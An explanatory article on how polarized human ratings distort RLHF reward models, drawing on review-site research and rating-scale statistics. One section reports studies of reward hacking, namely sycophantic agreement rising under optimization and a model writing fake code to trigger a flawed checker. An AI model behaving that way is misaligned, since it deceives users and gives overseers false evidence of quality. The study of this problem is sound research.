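# Polarized human ratings and the reward models trained on them

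## How human scores become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how highly people would rate the response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

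The reward model learns from human judgments. Scores on shopping and review sites are known to cluster at the top and bottom of the scale. This distribution is called polarized, or J-shaped when the top end is much larger. People with moderate opinions often do not rate, and raters use the scale in different ways. Chatbot users and paid raters may have similar habits. How much this affects the policy depends on how developers convert scores into rewards and use those rewards to train it.

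### From a judgment to a label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, works through an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

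A developer can record that judgment as a rating, a pairwise comparison, or a thumbs up or down. A rating scores one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 (often called a Likert rating). The Zuma answer might get a 2 and the Ramaphosa answer a 5. A pairwise comparison records only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so it doesn't show whether both were poor. A thumbs up or down is in effect a rating on a two-point scale. It is normally optional in a chat product, and most of what users think of the responses never reaches the developer.

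RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations, which are good responses that people wrote. Demonstrations are expensive, and as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The fine-tuned model generates the responses that people judge. It also serves as the reference policy, the starting point that later training should stay close to.

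### Two ways to fit the reward

Developers typically build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. This number, written r(x, y), is the reward the model assigns to response y on prompt x. Training adjusts the network to minimize a loss, which measures its error on the human labels.

For ratings the simplest loss is the squared error. If s is the human score, the loss is

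(r(x, y) − s)²

The Ramaphosa answer got a 5, so a model that predicts 3.5 for it has a loss of 2.25. Raising the prediction to 4.5 cuts the loss to 0.25. When several people rate the same response, the prediction with the smallest total loss is the mean of their scores. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 therefore pull the reward toward 3.67, a score nobody gave, and anything that shifts the mean of the scores received also shifts the reward.

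Comparisons need a different loss because there is no score to match. The standard choice rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If y is the response that the rater chose, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

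If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater picks Ramaphosa is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the rater picks Zuma. Over many comparisons of the same pair, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses one answer over the other, which is about 1 if 73% of raters choose it and about 2.9 if 95% do. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose an answer, rather than how much better they think it is. If raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that developers most often make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

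*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small mean squared error on individual scores also limits the error in the predicted pairwise preferences. But the guarantee applies to error relative to the true scores, so a model can fit distorted ratings very closely and get no benefit from it.

### From the reward to the policy

In the last stage developers train the policy to earn a high reward while staying near the reference policy. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. A large β makes movement expensive, and a small β allows aggressive optimization. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the known exact solution to this problem:

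π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum, but it shows which features of the reward can matter. At this optimum, training has multiplied the odds between any two responses by exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose the reference policy gives the Zuma answer 60% of the time and the Ramaphosa answer 40%.

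| Reward, Ramaphosa | Reward, Zuma | β | Trained policy answers Ramaphosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 11.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |

Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, because the extra factor appears in every term and Z(x) cancels it. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Widening the gap between the two rewards from 1 to 2, however, changes the policy considerably.

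This means that only some distortions of human scores are harmful. If raters score every response to a prompt one point too high, the squared-error loss will make the reward model's scores one point too high as well, but the optimal policy won't change. The policy will change if raters are more generous to one response than to another, or if they give similar scores to responses that differ greatly in quality.

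The size of the gaps between rewards matters in KL-regularized training. The first and third rows of the table rank the two answers identically but lead to different policies. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is correct for best-of-N, where a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, because changing the gaps without changing the order leaves the winner the same.

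### What optimization does to errors

Reward misspecification is a systematic difference between what the reward model rewards and the quality its builders wanted to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as any failure of the reward to preserve the true order of preference. The wider definition is more useful for ratings because the optimal policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

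Only some errors in the labels lead to misspecification. If raters make independent mistakes with a standard deviation of one point, as often too high as too low, the mean of 100 ratings is typically off by about 0.1 points, and the mean of 10,000 by about 0.01. But if the same raters also score long answers 0.3 points too high, those answers are still 0.3 too high after 10,000 ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this distinction to raters who work under stress. Random effects of stress average out with more labels, while a persistent shift in one direction can remain even if the raters never influence each other. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no measurements yet, but the statistics are the same whatever causes the shift.

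The same 0.3 error in the reward has a larger effect on the policy when optimization is harder, meaning β is lower. Suppose the reference policy produces two answers of equal quality, one long and one short, equally often. With β at 1, the long answer's share rises from 50% to 57%. With β at 0.1 it rises to 95%, and with β at 0.05 to more than 99%.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) formalizes this by splitting the reward into true quality and a spurious part that people happened to reward. As β shrinks, the spurious part can dominate which responses the policy produces. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves when training makes any given trait of a response, such as length or flattery, more common. At the optimum, this happens exactly when the trait correlates positively with the exponentiated reward, exp(r/β)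 in the formula above, among the reference policy's own responses.

They also tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses got the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-reward response out of N made agreement more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the rest. A similar thing happens with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew toward longer responses in the preference data.

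The cleanest comparison of random and systematic errors comes from an experiment without human scores. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic, using a program to check the answers, and deliberately introduced errors into the program. Moderate random flips of the reward slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. When the program instead accepted any output containing the word "python", the model began writing fake code with arbitrary results. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors because, unlike random ones, they depend on properties of the response.

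Tolerance for random error has limits, though. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. Checking arithmetic is very different from judging an essay, so these percentages should not be applied to human ratings, although the mechanism probably can be.

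Noise averages out only as the data grow, and whatever remains when the reward model is finished becomes a fixed part of the reward. The policy can then find responses whose scores are too high by luck. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This holds with or without label noise. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, and so supports a gain only about 1.4 times as large. Optimizing beyond what the data can support risks making the policy worse.

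The harm from a reward error also depends on which responses it affects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model that wrong rewards do little harm on responses the policy almost never produces, and that underrating a mediocre response can even help by keeping the policy from settling on it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) identifies errors among the highest-reward responses as the main danger, because optimization pushes the policy toward them. This is a problem for J-shaped ratings. If raters give a 5 to everything from decent to superb, their scores cannot separate the responses on which the reward model most needs to be accurate.

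### Three causes of a pile-up

Scores can cluster at the ends of the scale because of who chose to answer, how they used the scale, or real differences in quality or taste. Only the first two causes are distortions, and each of the three needs a different remedy.

Selection determines which experiences get rated. Say 100 people read a response, and 20 would give it a 5, 60 a 3 and 20 a 1, for a mean of 3. If ratings come from half of the people who would give a 5, a quarter of those who would give a 1 and one in twenty of the rest, the developer receives ten 5s, three 3s and five 1s. The mean of these is about 3.6, and collecting more ratings in the same way will not bring it down. The developer has to either estimate the response rate (the probability that a user with a given experience leaves feedback) and correct for it, or get ratings from people who would not otherwise have left any.

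Scale use is how a rater turns a private judgment into a score. Some people give a 5 to anything acceptable and a 1 to anything else, so their scores may be extreme even when their opinions are moderate. Collecting ratings from the silent users would not correct this. The developer needs to estimate each rater's cut points, the levels of private judgment at which that person moves from one score to the next, or ask the question in a different format.

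The third possibility is that the extreme scores reflect what raters really think. A dataset may contain both excellent and terrible responses, in which case the scores are accurate and pulling them toward the middle would misspecify the reward. Or one response may delight some people and annoy others. No statistical correction can resolve that disagreement, since both groups are sincere, so the developer has to decide how to combine their judgments. All three causes can be present in the same dataset, and a histogram of the scores will not show which ones are.

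## Why online ratings cluster at the extremes

Researchers have studied the causes of polarized scores mostly in online reviews, which are public and number in the hundreds of millions. Researchers can also ask other people to rate the same products and compare their scores with those that volunteers posted.

### The shape of posted ratings

*Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) analyzed more than four million Amazon ratings from 2005. About 78% of the ratings for books, 73% for DVDs and 72% for videos were four or five stars. The ratings also had a smaller peak at one star, with few in between, which makes the distribution J-shaped.

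Hu and colleagues also found two peaks in the ratings of individual products, so a mixture of good and bad products can't fully explain the shape. Among products with at least 20 reviews, a statistical test rejected a single peak for about 90%. Even products that averaged three stars tended to have many high ratings and many low ones, with few in between.

Amazon is an extreme case, though. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) compiled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. It measured polarity as the share of ratings at the two ends of a five-point scale, which would be 40% if people used all five scores equally often. More than two-thirds of the platforms had polarized distributions by this measure, but the film sites MovieLens and Netflix and the beer site RateBeer averaged below 30%. The strongest predictor of a platform's polarity was how many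 reviews each reviewer had written, which accounted for 39% of the variation between platforms. On platforms where people review more things, more of their scores fall in the middle.

### What happens when everyone rates

Hu and colleagues gave the same music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to rate it on a website that looked like Amazon's. Sixty did, and their ratings had a single peak and a mean of 3.12. Only 3% of the ratings were five stars, and 7% were one star. On Amazon, the same CD had a mean of 3.54, with almost half of its ratings at five stars and 17% at one star.

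They attribute the difference to two biases. The first is purchasing bias, which occurs because people who expect to dislike a CD don't buy it and so never give it one star. The second is under-reporting bias, which occurs because buyers with moderate opinions are less likely to post than buyers who want to "brag or moan". Purchasing bias raises the scores and under-reporting bias reduces the share of middling ones, which together produce a J-shaped distribution. The three researchers returned to the subject in 2017 and, according to *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024), renamed the first bias acquisition bias. They also found that shoppers know about both biases but correct for them only partly, and that firms can adjust their prices in response.

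The CD experiment can't separate the two biases, because the students had neither bought the CD nor chosen to review it. It also covers only one product and 60 people. Schoenmueller and colleagues ran a cleaner test of under-reporting with about 300 master's students. They asked some to review the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read, and others to review the restaurant or book they would be most likely to review. Everyone had experienced what they were rating, so purchasing bias could not explain a difference between the groups. The first group's ratings peaked at four stars, while the ratings from the group that chose what to review were polarized.

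The largest comparison comes from Yahoo's LaunchCast music radio service, whose listeners could rate whatever song was playing on a five-point scale. In 2006, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked 5,400 listeners to rate ten songs each, picked at random from a pool of 1,000. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) compares these ratings with those the same people had already chosen to give songs in the pool. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs.

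Part of that gap reflects exposure, because LaunchCast used people's ratings to play them more songs they were likely to enjoy. But the listeners also said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

Ratings can cluster at one extreme even when people don't choose what they rate. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) compares 2,361 Yahoo users' ratings of songs they chose with their ratings of random songs. For the chosen songs, one star was the most common score and five stars came second. For the random songs, the peak at five disappeared, and each higher score was rarer than the one below it. Most people apparently don't like most songs, so a cluster at one end can be an accurate record of opinion.

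### Why moderate users stay silent

Frequent reviewers give extreme scores less often than infrequent reviewers, even when they rate the same things. Schoenmueller and colleagues compared the most and least frequent reviewers of each of 36,882 restaurants on Yelp. One- and five-star ratings made up 57% of the infrequent reviewers' scores and 36% of the frequent reviewers'. The researchers also surveyed 95 Yelp users and found that those who wrote more reviews had reviewed a larger share of the restaurants they visited, which suggests that they were less selective about what they reviewed. Stoikov and colleagues found that after Yelp users have given about five ratings, their typical distribution shifts from polarized to a peak at four stars. *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020) finds that the tendency toward extreme and negative ratings is also weaker among hotel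 reviewers who are used to posting.

These comparisons fit the selection account, but they are weaker evidence for it than the experiments, because practice might also teach people to use the middle of the scale.

There are two main explanations for the silence. One is that people get less out of posting a moderate opinion, so it isn't worth the effort. The other is that they forget. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, model forgetting as attrition. In each period a customer posts with probability r, and one who hasn't posted drops out for good with probability φ. The share who ever post is then

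r / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − r))

Suppose that everyone who is still interested in posting a review has a 5% chance of doing so each day. If 10% of the people with extreme experiences lose interest each day, about 34% of them eventually post. If 40% of the people with moderate experiences lose interest each day, only 12% eventually post. The posted reviews are skewed toward the extremes even though interested people in both groups were equally likely to post on any given day.

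Reminder emails can distinguish the two explanations. A reminder should lower the share of extreme reviews if moderate customers have mostly forgotten to write one, but the model predicts that the share will rise if they don't think a review is worth writing. Brandes and colleagues tested this with a European travel site, which randomly assigned customers to get a reminder one, two, five or nine days after their trip. On the first day, 55% of reviews from customers who were sent a reminder that day were extreme (1, 2, 3 or 6 on a six-point scale), compared with 61% from customers who hadn't been sent one yet. The result held under a narrower definition of extreme. Both ends of the distribution shrank, so the average rating barely moved in most comparisons.

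The effort of leaving a rating probably matters too. Schoenmueller and colleagues report a field experiment with yourXpert, a German service platform, in which 90.4% of ratings were one or five stars before any reminder, 83.5% after a reminder, and 79.9% after a second reminder that offered €5. People who respond late may differ in other ways, so the last drop doesn't clearly show that payment helped. About four in five ratings were still extreme, so either many moderate customers still hadn't left ratings or most customers of this service had strong opinions.

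### Prompted ratings are not a random sample

Asking for ratings tends to make them less extreme, but it can move the average in either direction. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) analyzed 238,809 reviews from four online retailers. Customers who responded to an email gave 4.3 stars on average, while people who came to the website on their own gave 3.88, so the volunteers were, if anything, too negative. The difference was as large as half a star. Airbnb got the opposite result when it offered guests coupons for reviewing properties that had no reviews yet. Those reviews were more negative than the ones guests posted unprompted, according to *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026).

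Selection alone can't explain the half-star gap, because the retailers' emails changed more than who responded. Every email reviewer was a verified buyer, while almost none of the website reviewers were. The email form also hid earlier reviews, which the website displayed.

The newest evidence comes from Steam, a video game store where reviews are either positive or negative, like a thumb up or down. In October 2019 Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play, so players who gave up on a game earlier never saw the prompt. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare players just above and just below that threshold, before and after the change. After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the threshold as just below it, and the share of positive reviews just above it had risen by 6.6 percentage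 points relative to the share just below.

The score also became less responsive. Before the change, 73% of a monthly shift in opinion among players in their first two hours appeared in reviews from just above the threshold. Afterwards only 18% did. Just below the threshold, the figure fell much less, from 81% to 64%. One reason is that the extra reviews were about half as sensitive to changes in a game. The other is that the same change in opinion moves the positive share, R, less when R is already high. A small change in the log odds of a positive review moves R by R(1 − R) times that change, and this multiplier is 0.25 when half the reviews are positive but only 0.09 when 90% are.

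The full distribution behind volunteered ratings is rarely known. Academic conferences are an exception when the scores of all submitted papers are available. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) compares these scores with those that people report on Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, and finds that the reported scores are too high. At least three groups of users contribute to this bias, so changing one group's behavior would not remove it.

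### Other explanations

*Online Reviews* (Bondi and Rossi, 2026) breaks a rating down into the quality of the experience, the person's expectations, the context, strategic distortion, individual taste and the decision to review. Several of these could make ratings cluster at the extremes even without selection.

People may copy earlier ratings. Sterner describes a field experiment on a social news site in which a fake positive first vote raised the probability of later positive votes by 32%. Earlier ratings also affect who posts. In *Online Product Opinions*, Moe and Schweidel find that positive ratings encourage posting and negative ones discourage it, and that occasional posters tend to follow the majority while active ones tend to differ from it. But copying can't be what starts the polarization, because Schoenmueller and colleagues found that the first reviews of 2.3 million books on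 Amazon and almost 80,000 restaurants on Yelp were already polarized.

Fake reviews are another possible cause, since their writers usually want to make a product look wonderful or terrible. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimate that fake reviews on Amazon shift sales from honest to dishonest sellers. Fake reviews probably make the peaks on some sites taller, but students reviewing a restaurant for course credit had no product to promote, and their scores were still polarized when they could choose what to review.

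Rating inflation explains the peak at five stars better than the smaller peak at one star. Stoikov and colleagues cite research in which average ratings on the freelancing site oDesk rose by one star over seven years, and almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged 4.5 stars or more. Inflation sometimes results from pressure to avoid low scores. On Uber, a rating below five can put a driver's account at risk. On eBay, before a 2008 reform, sellers retaliated against more than a third of buyers' negative reviews, according to Sterner. Pressure to avoid low scores doesn't explain why one star is more common than two.

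Scale conventions are harder to dismiss, since five stars may have come to mean only "no complaints". Schoenmueller and colleagues find less polarity on platforms with longer scales, which fits this idea, although those platforms also tend to attract people who rate a lot. The Yahoo study offers a partial check. About 1,700 ratings in the random sample were for songs that the same person had already rated, and the two scores agreed well, so a change in how people used the scale doesn't explain the lower scores for random songs. But we can't tell from this agreement where a rater's cut points are, because someone who always gives either a one or a five would also be consistent.

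Finally, opinions may be divided. The CD experiment counts against this for an ordinary product, and so does the travel experiment, because a reminder email can't change what happened on a holiday. Neither experiment rules out divided opinions about a particular restaurant or book. The evidence that selection causes much of the polarization is strong, because several experiments changed who rated, or what they rated, and the shape of the distribution changed too. The evidence on how much scale use and real disagreement contribute is much weaker, and their contribution surely differs between platforms.

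### What selection does to averages

Selection distorts some products' average ratings more than others, so it can change how products rank. Hu and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which private opinions of a product vary around its true quality, and only people whose opinion falls below one cutoff or above another post a review. Leaving purchasing bias aside, the posted average is right only if the true quality is exactly halfway between the cutoffs.

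Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, opinions of each product vary around its quality with a standard deviation of 0.2, and people post only if their opinion is below 0.3 or above 0.7. A product with a quality of 0.5 gets a posted average of 0.5, but one at 0.6 gets 0.72 and one at 0.4 gets 0.28, so a true difference of 0.2 becomes 0.44. The products stay in the correct order because the example assumes that opinions are equally spread out for each one. When some products divide people more than others, the order can change.

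Consider two items with 10,000 users each and the same invented response rates.

| Stars | Response rate | Item A, true share | Item A, ratings posted | Item B, true share | Item B, ratings posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0 | 5% | 50 |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 0 | 15% | 30 |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 10 | 30% | 30 |
| 4 | 2% | 85% | 170 | 20% | 40 |
| 5 | 15% | 5% | 75 | 30% | 450 |
| Mean | | 3.95 | about 4.25 | 3.55 | 4.35 |

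If all users posted ratings, A would average 0.4 stars more than B, but B's posted average is about 0.1 stars higher. Most of A's users think it deserves a four, and people who would give a four seldom post. B's fans are 30% of its users but post 75% of its ratings. B also gets more than twice as many ratings as A, which could make its score look more trustworthy.

A reward model that learned these posted averages would pass the error on to the policy trained with it. Suppose A and B are two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, a policy trained on the true means would choose A about 98% of the time, while one trained on the posted means would choose it just over a quarter of the time.

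The reversal depends on how much response rates vary with opinion. In this example, people who would give a five are 15 times as likely to post as people who would give a three. The Yahoo listeners reported a much smaller difference. If response rates matched the shares of listeners who said they rate "very often," A would average about 4.0 and B about 3.8. Selection would roughly halve A's lead but not reverse it. A developer therefore needs to know how strongly opinion affects the decision to respond.

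Average online ratings seem to lose information because people choose whether to post a rating. Schoenmueller and colleagues asked 146 online workers to rate popular songs and compared their averages with Amazon's. The workers' averages explained 17% of the variation in the songs' Amazon sales rank, while Amazon's own averages explained 0.4%, even though Amazon's customers could see them. For 150 films, critics' scores had a correlation of 0.79 with ratings on the film site IMDb and 0.37 with ratings on Amazon. The IMDb reviewers had written an average of 367 reviews each, and the Amazon reviewers had written four. The two sites attract different people, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

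### From reviews to AI feedback

None of these experiments involved chatbots, so applying their results to AI feedback requires some inference. The closest match is voluntary feedback, such as a thumbs up or down. Users form an opinion of a response before deciding whether to click, so under-reporting can work as it does on Amazon. Something like purchasing bias can also occur. People who found a chatbot useless for legal questions stop asking it legal questions, and their opinion drops out of the data. A pop-up that asks for feedback late in a conversation would miss everyone who had already left, as Steam's prompt did.

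Selection may be weaker in chat, because clicking a thumb takes less effort than writing a review and gives users no audience to brag or moan to. Brandes and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people were more likely to share extreme reviews when reviewing was costly. But LaunchCast listeners, who could rate a song while it played and did so largely to improve their own station, still reported rating songs less often when they felt neutral about them. LaunchCast ratings resemble chat ratings more than Amazon reviews do, so the radio study is the better guide to how people use thumbs.

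Paid annotators are more like the students with the CD. They rate whatever the developer assigns them, even when they have no strong feelings about it. If their scores cluster at the extremes, the more likely causes are how they use the scale and real differences in the responses or in their tastes. But like the students, they didn't choose what to rate. An annotator with no interest in tax law may give a three to a tax answer that the person who needed it would have given a five.

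## Finding out why scores pile up at the ends of the scale

Selection, scale use and real differences can all produce the same histogram, but they affect the rest of the data differently, and some of these effects are easy to check. Scale use needs the most explanation because the experiments on online reviews provide little evidence about it.

### How cut points turn moderate judgments into extreme scores

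Statisticians often model a rater's private judgment as a number s plus some random noise. On a five-point scale, four cut points, c₁ to c₄, divide the possible judgments into five stretches, one for each score. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, then

P(score ≤ k) = σ(c_k − s)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of one particular score is the difference between two neighboring values of this formula. Statisticians call this the ordered logit model. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply it to graded comparisons, where a later section takes it up as a way to train reward models. Here it is useful for diagnosis.

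Suppose two raters both think a response is slightly better than neutral, so that s = 1 for each, but one has widely spaced cut points and the other has closely spaced ones.

| Score | Cut points at −3, −1, 1, 3 | Cut points at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 38% | 8% |
| 4 | 38% | 9% |
| 5 | 12% | 60% |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The second rater's scores are J-shaped even without selection. The two raters have the same opinion of the response, but their average scores differ by 0.4.

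Narrow cut points also change the gaps between responses' average ratings. If s rises from 0 to 1, the second rater's average rises by 0.89 points and the first rater's by 0.48. If s rises from 2 to 3, the second rater's average rises by only 0.30, compared with 0.41 for the first. So a rater with narrow cut points exaggerates differences between middling responses and shrinks differences between good ones, which the policy is most likely to exploit.

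More ratings from the second rater would not prove that the cut points are narrow. The formula gives the same shares for a third rater with the wide cut points, a much stronger opinion (s = 5) and five times as much noise, because multiplying the cut points, the judgment and the noise by five leaves the shares unchanged. Many fives and ones from one person could therefore mean narrow cut points or strong opinions that vary a lot. To tell which, a developer has to see how other people score the same responses, or how the same person judges them in another format.

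### Extreme response style

Survey researchers use the term "extreme response style" for a person's tendency to choose the ends of a scale somewhat independently of the question. In the cut-point model, a person with this style has cut points that are close together.

Extreme response style seems to be very common. *How Extreme Is It Anyways?* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 1,457 datasets from PISA, an international survey of students aged about 15. Each dataset held one country's answers to one set of four-point questions in one year. In every dataset, a model that let students differ in extreme response style fitted better than a standard model that didn't. The best-fitting models usually treated an answer as two decisions, first whether to agree and then how strongly. Response style had about as much influence on the second decision as the attitude the questions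 were meant to measure. The students had nothing at stake, though, and paid annotators with guidelines and quality checks may be more disciplined.

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, counted how often high school students chose a 1 or a 7 on 57 seven-point questions. American students did so 15.0 times on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If they had all had the same tendency to choose the extremes and had answered each question independently, the standard deviation would have been about 3 at most. Some of the extra variation must reflect real attitudes, since many of the questions covered related subjects, but differences in response style could also account for much of it.

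People also keep their response style for years. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (Wetzel, Ludtke and colleagues, 2016) found that stable traits accounted for 49 to 59% of the variation in response styles at any one time in a German panel. In *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010) surveyed the same people twice, a year apart, with entirely different questions, and again found an important stable part. Demographics explained little of it, so a developer who wants to know a rater's style has to measure it rather than infer it from age or sex.

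How often people use the ends of a scale in one task only roughly predicts how often they do so in another. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) asked 2,965 students to rate their own conscientiousness and then that of 30 fictional people described in short texts. Students who used the ends more for the fictional people also did so for themselves, but the correlation was only 0.26. The self-ratings consisted of just six answers, so the true correlation is probably stronger. Still, it would be safer to measure annotators' use of the ends on chatbot responses than on a personality questionnaire.

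Countries differ on average in how often people choose extreme ratings, but much less than individuals do. In the 1995 survey, students in Japan, Taiwan and Canada chose an end point 12.4 to 13.0 times on average, compared with 15.0 in the United States. Among the raters of the fictional people, differences between the 22 samples accounted for 8.2% of the variation in extreme responding. Hong Kong had the lowest rate and Changchun, in northeastern China, the highest, so a rater's nationality is a crude guide to how extremely they will rate. Language may also matter. Harzing, a management researcher, found that people give more extreme answers to questionnaires in their native language and more middling ones to questionnaires in English.

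These differences distort averages more in some cases than in others. In the 1995 survey, merging the points at each end of the scale left the differences between the four countries' averages about the same. Mõttus and colleagues found a larger effect. Adjusting for response style left individual students in almost the same order, but it moved Hong Kong up 11 places in the ranking of samples by conscientiousness. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) reanalyzed a finding from 45 countries that people's reported experience of love first rises and then falls with economic development. Allowing for extreme response style weakened the curve, and the data no longer ruled out a flat one.

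Something similar could happen to a reward model if different groups rate responses in different languages. A group whose cut points are close together would score middling responses further apart, and the policy would then change more in that group's language than in others, even if all the groups had the same opinions.

### The scores behind reward models

The distribution of scores varies widely across published datasets for reward models. The clearest J shape is in scores given by users. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) analyzes 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa customers and a chatbot. At the end of each conversation, the chatbot asked users how likely they were to talk to it again, on a scale from one to five. The shares of scores from one to five were 10.7%, 11.2%, 15.7%, 18.4% and 44.0%. More than half of the scores were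 at the two ends, although there was no second peak at one. The researchers kept only conversations of ten turns, which excluded users who gave up early, some of whom may have disliked the chatbot.

Paid annotators' scores form distributions of several different shapes. Nvidia's researchers have released a series of datasets in which contractors score responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The researchers published means and standard deviations (SDs), which are enough to calculate limits on the share of scores at the ends of the scale. For a whole-number score x, the quantity x(4 − x) is 0 for a score of 0 or 4, 3 for a score of 1 or 3, and 4 for a score of 2. Its average equals 4 × mean − mean² − SD². Dividing that average by 4 gives the smallest possible share of scores from 1 to 3, and dividing it by 3 gives the largest. The remaining scores must be 0 or 4.

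The table applies this to figures from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). I assume the scores are whole numbers, so an even spread would again put 40% of them at the ends.

| Scores | Mean | SD | Share at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 2.79 | 0.98 | 19–39% |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 45–59% |
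| HelpSteer2, correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 51–64% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 70–78% |
| HelpSteer2, complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0–14% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0–14% |

HelpSteer's ratings are not polarized. Those in Open Assistant, an earlier dataset in which volunteers rated quality, don't seem to be either, since their mean (2.57) and standard deviation (0.99) on the same scale are similar. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores are moderately polarized, and at least two-thirds of its coherence scores are 4, the top of the scale. The researchers attribute the high coherence scores to newer models seldom writing incoherently. If so, the clustering is accurate.

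General extreme response style is unlikely to explain much of the polarization in HelpSteer2. The same annotators rated all five attributes, and people who choose the ends of the scale whatever the question would have done so for complexity and verbosity too. A simpler explanation is that the responses varied more in quality than those in HelpSteer. One model wrote all the responses in HelpSteer, while those in HelpSteer2 came from several generations of models and from people, and the researchers deliberately varied their style. But annotators could still have had narrow cut points for helpfulness alone.

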